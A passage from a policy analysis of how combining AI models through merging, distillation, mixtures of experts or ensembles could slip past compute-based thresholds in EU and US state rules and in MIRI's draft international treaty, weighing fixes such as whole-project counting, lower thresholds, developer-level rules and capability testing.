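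The evidence supports the rule less well when the combined models share no base model. Ten separately pretrained models would count in full, though nobody has shown that merging them produces anything close to a single model trained with the same total compute. Casper and colleagues designed their count to be hard to manipulate, and don't claim that it measures capability precisely. They accept that some cases will remain unclear, such as basic research that later benefits a model. A teacher model that serves several students is similarly unclear, because Casper and colleagues' principles include no method for dividing its compute among them.

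Ensembles may also escape the proposal to count a project's total compute. Casper and colleagues define an AI system as one or more models combined with other software, but their first principle covers the compute used to develop a model. Ten models that a developer built for one product seem like a single project in the ordinary sense, but a regulator would still have to decide that the project's total compute applies to the system, because no single model used that much.

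### Free models and the six-month rule

Casper and colleagues make an exception for open resources that a developer gets for free from others. One reason is that the origins of open models and datasets are often too poorly documented for anyone to establish how much compute went into them. The other is that everyone already has access to these resources, so anyone can effortlessly reach the level of capability they provide.

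This exempts Mixture-of-Agents, the clearest real case of combining other developers' models. Its six open models would add nothing to the compute total of whoever combined them. The same applies to a merge or a mixture of experts built from downloaded models. The argument about available capability is weaker for these systems, because a combination may be able to do things that none of its freely available parts can.

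Without a further rule, a developer could also train a base model, release the weights, and then build its next project on them without counting the compute used to train them. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators still count anything the same developer released recently, for example in the six months before the new project began.

A developer could wait seven months. Waiting would put it at a disadvantage, because at fivefold annual growth, frontier training compute increases by a factor of about 2.6 in that time, and competitors would have the published model too. This could be enough to deter a company close to the frontier, but it would matter less to a developer that wanted to stay under a threshold permanently.

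Casper and colleagues would also exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that developers have no reason to cut that work. They would allow reasonable estimates, but require an itemised report that an auditor can check. They also want a separate threshold for cost, because a developer can trade compute for money. For example, paying people to write text costs much more than generating it with a model, but avoids the large amount of compute the model would use. In the case of fifty teachers, a cost threshold would give auditors a second record to compare with the reported FLOP.

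### The case for a narrower count

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, published guidance in 2024 that would leave out much of this compute. According to Casper and colleagues, the Forum recommends counting only end-to-end training, excluding recomputations and discarded branches, and letting the method of calculation vary with the context. Casper and colleagues agree with the Forum that estimates should be allowed, but argue that its other recommendations would let developers hide substantial parts of their work.

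There are good practical arguments for some of these exclusions. Recomputation saves memory during training by having the chips discard intermediate results and calculate them again when needed, which can raise the compute used from about 6 FLOP per parameter and token to about 8. A training run that would otherwise use 8 × 10^25 FLOP would then use almost 1.07 × 10^26 and pass the American threshold. Counting recomputation therefore penalises a developer for having less memory, even though the finished model would be the same.

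Discarded branches are harder to judge. A developer that trains ten candidates and keeps the best may get a slightly better model than it would from one attempt, but that model still used only one candidate's training compute. Counting all ten would overstate that compute considerably. Developers also run many experiments that benefit several later models, and assigning each experiment to a project would take detailed records and some arbitrary decisions.

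But if the nine rejected models generate training text for the tenth, or score its answers, their training has contributed to it. A rule that excludes discarded branches needs a way to detect this, and a developer's list of training runs would not show it. Auditors would need to know which models generated data for the final one or scored its output. The itemised reports that Casper and colleagues propose could include this information, and a regulator could require it even under the narrower count.

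### Lower thresholds for reused models

Pistillo and Villalobos instead propose a threshold that depends on the technique. They group distillation with related methods that use existing models to train a new one, and suggest two changes for all of these methods.

The first change would bring a student under the rules whenever its teacher is above the threshold, even if the developer never released the teacher. Like New York's repealed clause, it would have no effect when the teacher is below the threshold. Their second change would lower the threshold for any model trained this way to account for the compute the technique saves, which they estimate at up to a factor of ten. A tenfold reduction would put the American threshold for such models at 10^25 FLOP and the EU's at 10^24.

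In the United States, the lower threshold would cover some students of sub-threshold teachers, such as a student trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It would not cover the copy of the base model in the fifty-specialist example, at a little over 5 × 10^24 FLOP, however much training its teachers had received.

The factor of ten is also uncertain. Pistillo and Villalobos base it partly on student models much smaller than their teachers, such as TinyBERT, which is 7.5 times smaller than BERT. But a smaller student doesn't save that much compute unless it performs as well as the teacher. In one comparison they present, distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute, a factor of 2.5.

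Their most relevant evidence for combining is a 2018 experiment by Schmitt and colleagues, in which several specialist agents taught one student by reinforcement learning. The student needed about a tenth as many steps to match an agent trained from scratch, and ended up 42 percent better. A language model distilled from many general teachers may save much more or much less training.

Fine-tuning would count only once it exceeded 15 percent of the original training compute. This is more lenient than the state laws, which include any fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos chose 15 percent because they calculated that 14.4 percent more compute lowers a model's loss by a noticeable 2 percent. The calculation assumes that the whole loss shrinks as compute grows:

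0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

Most of the loss is a floor that training can't remove. For a model of 10^24 FLOP, the corrected Chinchilla formula predicts an improvement of only about 0.2 percent from the same extra compute, and a 2 percent improvement would take roughly six times the compute. Their limit may still be convenient for excluding small adjustments, but the Chinchilla data don't support the idea that new general abilities appear at that point.

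They also recommend lower thresholds for model expansion, in which a developer builds a trained model's weights into a larger network and then trains that network. They estimate that this saves 20 to 76 percent of the compute, and would set the American threshold for it at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 2 × 10^25 to be cautious. An assembled mixture of experts is similar, since it is also a larger network built from trained weights, but they don't discuss mixtures.

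The proposal for inference is the only one that could cover an ensemble based on the compute the ensemble uses. If a developer uses far more compute on each answer than is usual for a model of that size, the proposal would convert the excess into training compute and add it to the total. Ten models that all answer every question use ten times the inference compute of one, so the ensemble could count as a substantially larger model.

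Such a rule would be difficult to apply. The amount of training that extra inference can replace varies widely between tasks, and a user can change the amount of inference long after a regulator has classified the model. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves expect enforcement to be hard for mathematics and code, where extra inference can replace so much training that regulators would have to monitor hundreds of smaller models.

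### Regulating the developer

The rules could also apply to a company based on its size or its total spending on AI. Epoch AI and Google DeepMind's policy newsletter suggest this to avoid arguments about which kinds of compute to count. Casper and colleagues say policymakers may prefer to regulate developers or families of models, because models built from the same base often behave alike.

For combined models, this approach would spare a regulator from deciding whether fifty training runs produced one model or fifty, because the same company did them all. Revenue and spending also appear in a company's accounts, where an auditor can check them, so using them would suit two of California's criteria for new definitions, simplicity and outside verification.

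Existing laws don't count a developer's whole project. The revenue tests in the three states apply only to companies that already have a frontier model, so a large company with fifty models, each trained with just under 10^26 FLOP, is not a frontier developer under those laws unless some combination of the models counts as a frontier model.

The FRONTIER Act comes closer because it also counts spending. Under that bill, a large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. For a "very large" developer, which must undergo outside assessment, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. But a company must first have a frontier model to qualify as either. The revenue condition would also exclude from both groups a well-funded startup that has large training costs but no sales.

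A law based on spending alone would need a limit low enough to cover many small runs. Pistillo and Villalobos cite an estimate of about $100 million for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. At that rate, fifty runs of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $500 million, half of the FRONTIER Act's lower spending limit. Salaries, data and experiments would add to this total, though cheaper computing would reduce it. A much lower limit would also cover companies that have no models near the frontier but spend heavily on many unrelated ones, such as speech recognisers and recommendation systems.

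Regulating the developer works least well when several firms each train a part. Suppose ten companies each spend 3 × 10^25 FLOP on one expert for a shared mixture, and an eleventh assembles the experts. Each company stays below the 10^26 FLOP threshold, although together they use three times that amount. FlexOlmo shows that this arrangement is technically possible at a small scale.

Rules on corporate groups would help only if one company controlled the others. Casper and colleagues go further by treating firms in a formal partnership as a single developer, which would cover the ten companies if they had a contract. They leave crowdsourced and similar projects to more detailed standards.

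New York's law and the Illinois bill have the broadest wording. Both define a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", whereas SB 53 doesn't itself define "person". Ten companies that planned the mixture together might therefore be one developer in New York. Their combined runs would still have to count towards a single frontier model, and the definition leaves open whether they would. It would be much harder to show that the companies had acted in concert if they had published their experts with no agreement about who would use them.

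## A proposed international halt with three compute limits

The EU and the American states attach duties to large training runs but let them go ahead. A ban would give developers a stronger reason to combine permitted models, because they couldn't lawfully train a larger one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty with such a ban for MIRI's Technical Governance Team, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop anyone from building AI that far exceeds human abilities until it can be done safely, which they think may take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a Coalition Technical Body would monitor training and update the technical rules. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for such a treaty.

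### The limits

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) restates the draft's three limits unchanged.

| Limit | Applies to | Effect above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Any training run | The developer must declare the run, get approval and accept monitoring |
| 10^23 FLOP | Post-training | A ban |
| 10^24 FLOP | Any training run | A ban |

To get approval, a developer must show the technical body all the training code and data and estimate the run's total compute. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must agree in writing. The run may use only techniques on a whitelist. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during and after training, and can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities. It can also grant exemptions, such as for medical technology or self-driving cars.

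The ban on training starts at 10^24 FLOP, well below the frontier. Training DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, MIRI estimates that a run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. It admits that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and calls the limit a gamble that 10^24 FLOP isn't enough to train one with the algorithms and data available when the treaty starts.

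Everyone could keep using models trained before then, including the 50 to 100 that had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues consider a ban on using these models unworkable because the weights of many are public. They think a coalition could still prevent large modifications to them, which is the purpose of the post-training limit.

### What counts as one run

The draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" using gradient-based or other search or learning methods. This includes pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The limits apply to each run separately, and no provision adds up the compute used in related runs. The draft has no rules on merging, distillation or ensembles.

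The closest thing to a rule for related runs covers hyperparameter searches, in which a developer trains many models to find out which settings work best. The definition includes large searches, so it seems to treat the training of several models as one process. The coalition might argue that ten runs planned for a single merge are also one process, but the phrase "an AI's parameters" fits a single model better.

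It is also unclear which models the post-training limit covers. The treaty text defines post-training as any run that follows a model's pretraining, whether the model is old or new, but Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that they meant the limit for models created before the treaty. A developer who trains a new model further may therefore use up to 10^23 FLOP per run under the text's definition, or up to 10^24 under the commentary's. Neither reading settles whether later training counts toward the original run's total, as it does under California's law.

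### Ten approved runs

Suppose a developer declares ten pretraining runs of just under 10^24 FLOP each, and the inspectors approve them all. The runs produce the ten 96-billion-parameter models from the earlier Chinchilla example. By Scher and colleagues' estimates, a run of this size takes about 12 days on 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, so the developer could finish all ten in four months for roughly ten million dollars. The total is about 10^25 FLOP, ten times the treaty's limit for one run.

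The table shows what would happen if the developer then combined the models. The compute figures are rough because they are extrapolated from much smaller experiments.

| Next step | Further compute | What the overseers would see | Rule that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging the weights directly | About 10^12 FLOP | Only the ten original models | Probably none |
| Training the models into alignment, then averaging | About 5 × 10^22 for each model aligned | A declared run | Approval, and perhaps the post-training limit |
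| Training an assembled mixture of experts jointly | About 3 × 10^24 | A declaration, which they would have to refuse | The ban above 10^24 |
| Distilling all ten into a new student | Just under 10^24 for the student, 3.3 × 10^24 for the teachers' predictions | A declared run, with the teachers visible in its code or data | Approval, or the ban if the teachers' predictions count |
| Running the ten as an ensemble | No training | Ordinary use of trained models | None of the training limits |

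Direct averaging takes about ten operations per parameter and involves no search or learning, so it probably isn't a training run. It also uses one ten-billionth of the compute that would require a declaration. But averaging separately trained networks without aligning them gives a useless model, and the alignment methods that work on language models are a form of training. In Theus and colleagues' experiments, alignment took about 5 percent as much training as one parent had received. At that rate, aligning nine of the ten models to the tenth would take 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP. This would exceed the post-training limit if the coalition treated the alignment as one run and applied that limit to new models.

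The estimate for a mixture of experts comes from Sukhbaatar and colleagues, whose joint stage took 23 percent of the compute they spent after Llama-2's training. At the same share, the joint stage here would use three times the compute the ban allows. FlexOlmo's method needs no joint stage, but its experts all start as copies of one finished model, so on the wider reading, each expert's training would count as post-training, which is limited to 10^23 FLOP. A shared model of 10^24 FLOP and ten such experts would total 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of what the ten separate runs used.

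Distillation is the least certain case. A new student starts from random weights, so its training counts as pretraining and may use up to 10^24 FLOP. The draft doesn't specify whether the teachers' predictions belong to the same "computational process". If they don't, the student can use the full 10^24 FLOP. If they do, the student and its ten teachers together use about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the developer would have to cut the student's own training to about 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP to stay within the limit.

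The coalition could still stop it, because inspectors from either country can withhold approval and the draft doesn't restrict their reasons. The technical body could also leave multi-teacher distillation off the whitelist, since the draft counts data generation and training algorithms among the methods it controls. However, MIRI describes the whitelist mainly as a way to keep out algorithms developed after the treaty starts. Merging and multi-teacher distillation already exist, so they would probably be allowed unless the coalition decided otherwise.

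A developer could also repeat distillation. Ruiloba Portilla describes a cycle in which a model uses a lot of inference compute to produce good training text, a new model of similar size learns from that text, and the better model then produces text for the next. Each training run could stay under 10^24 FLOP while the total grew. Ruiloba Portilla found no direct evidence that developers have completed such a cycle, but notes that the falling price of inference makes it easier, and considers it an unresolved challenge to the limits.

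The draft's list of controlled methods explicitly excludes prompting and other techniques that don't change a trained model's parameters. An ensemble doesn't change them either, so the ten models could answer questions together, using extra inference compute to make up for some of the training compute they lack.

The developer might not gain much, because no merge or distillation of separately pretrained models has matched a single run with the same total compute when fresh text was plentiful. Even a perfect combination would amount to only about a quarter of the compute used to train Llama 3 405B, a model anyone could keep using under the treaty. Newer training methods would make up some of the difference. Inspectors from both countries would also have to approve each of the 500 runs needed to equal Grok 4's training compute.

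### Specialists made from older models

Combining models would be a bigger problem for the post-training limit. A developer could take an open model from before the treaty and train ten specialists from it, each with just under 10^23 FLOP, for a total of nearly ten times the limit for one run. The reinforcement learning for Reflection's Beam model took around 4 × 10^23 FLOP on the lower of the two earlier estimates, so the limit would prevent one run of that size but not the ten specialist runs.

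Specialists trained from one base keep most of their gains when combined, unlike separately pretrained models. What they learned would overlap, so combining ten would add less than ten times the gains of one. But the combined model could easily have more added skills than the 10^23 FLOP training limit was expected to allow, and its base might already be close to the frontier.

Each specialist's training run would be large enough to need approval, so the overseers would know about all ten. They would also have the developer's code, data and compute estimates, which is much more than the European Commission or an American state normally gets. With that information, they could fairly easily administer a rule that adds up all post-training compute on the same base model. The rule would somewhat overstate the effect of separately trained specialists, but Scher and colleagues deliberately set their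 limits low because they consider a limit that is too high far more dangerous than one that is too low.

The rule would need an exception for unrelated users. Thousands of groups may fine-tune the same open model independently, and their combined compute would soon exceed any limit. The coalition could count only specialist models that one developer trained or that someone later combined. For the second group, it would also have to require whoever combines the models to declare the merge, because merging takes too little compute to come under the existing limits.

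### Research into better ways of combining

The draft also restricts research. It cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, so a fixed limit would soon permit much more capable models if research continued. The version published under the same title (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) still warns in its abstract that new development methods could make the agreement less effective.

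Two of the restrictions could cover work on combining models. One covers improvements to general-purpose training that greatly raise capability or "dramatically reduce" the compute needed. The other covers decentralised training that would make superintelligence possible outside monitored facilities, and methods "specifically optimized to evade" the compute limits. A division of the technical body would decide whether to monitor or prohibit a line of research. States could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research.

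Whether some of this work would be restricted would depend on its purpose. Ai2 built FlexOlmo to keep contributors' data private, not to evade a limit. But a future version that let many institutions build a frontier-class system from small parts could fall under the restriction on decentralised training whatever its purpose. Research on aligning separately trained networks might also be restricted if it began to save large amounts of compute. Banning that research would help keep the 10^24 FLOP limit effective.

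*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* examines single training runs spread over several sites. Such a run differs from combining finished models because its parts exchange updates throughout training and produce one model. Seferis and Fist (2026) argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that overseers can probably detect when a developer splits up a workload.

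### Limiting total compute or hardware

A treaty could instead limit the total training compute a developer uses in a year. The limit would apply whether the developer merged its models, distilled them or ran them side by side. With an annual limit of 10^24 FLOP, the developer in the example could train only one of its ten models in the first year. An annual limit resembles whole-project accounting, except that regulators would not have to decide which runs belong to the same project.

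The allowance would severely restrict ordinary research. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 32 H100s training continuously reach 10^24 FLOP in a year. MIRI compares a cluster of 16 H100s to that of a well-funded university lab, so two such labs would use up the whole allowance if the university counted as one developer. Failed experiments would count, as would weather and speech models that have little to do with general AI. A higher limit would give the university more room but let a company pool more runs. The allowance would also renew every year, so a developer could still train all ten models within a decade.

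Hardware limits are easier to check because inspectors can count chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would restrict access to the chips needed for large training runs, or allow only authorised operators to run data centres above a certain size. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a worldwide moratorium modelled partly on nuclear and chemical weapons agreements.

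A cap on chips would also restrict the use of existing models. A data centre with 100,000 H100s can reach 10^24 FLOP in under three hours, but a company may need that many chips to serve its customers. Scher and colleagues therefore let large data centres stay open and have inspectors verify that the chips run permitted work. They considered destroying chips or ending their production, which would give other countries more time to react if one country broke the treaty. They decided against this because too many benefits would be lost, but the draft allows the coalition to limit how many AI chips the world produces each year.

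The draft would require clusters larger than 16 H100s to be in monitored facilities, which is milder than a cap because owners could keep using them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues don't consider this rule onerous, because many researchers already rent distant computers. The approval process may be a heavier burden. A cluster of 16 H100s reaches 10^22 FLOP in about a week, so a university lab planning a longer run would have to show its code and data to the technical body and wait for American and Chinese inspectors. The lab could test a new training technique in that run only if the technique was on the whitelist.

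### Testing the finished system

Tests of ability apply equally well to a merged model, a distilled student or an ensemble, however much compute went into it. Limits based on ability would also avoid banning a weak merge because of the summed compute of its parts. Scher and colleagues would prefer such limits, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. MIRI adds that a dangerous model may be impossible to contain once it exists. Existing tests also may not reflect real use, and testers often fail to bring out everything a model can do.

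The draft backs up its compute limits with tests. The technical body may evaluate any model from a declared run, mainly to check whether the limits need to change. If the results are alarming, its director can immediately lower a limit for thirty days. Keeping the lower limit after that requires approval from both the United States and China. However, a lower limit would apply to every developer, including those who never combine models.

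The technical body could often test combinations before they become dangerous. It may already have copies of the finished models, so it could merge the first two or three, or run them together, and measure the gain. If the gain were large, inspectors could refuse the remaining training runs. The draft would need clearer wording to allow this, because it provides for tests of models created by declared training, and a plain average of ten models or an ensemble may not qualify.

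Testers could not try every combination, because ten models form 1,013 groups of two or more, and each group can be combined in several ways. They would have to choose the most promising combinations and might miss a capable one. If testing applied only to declared runs, it would burden ordinary research less than a limit on total compute, but developers would have to hand over their models and might have to wait for results.

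Ensembles would remain the hardest to control. Once the member models are public, anyone with enough chips can run them together in untested combinations. A treaty could prevent this only by controlling how people use trained models, which Scher and colleagues tried to avoid because it would require much more invasive monitoring.
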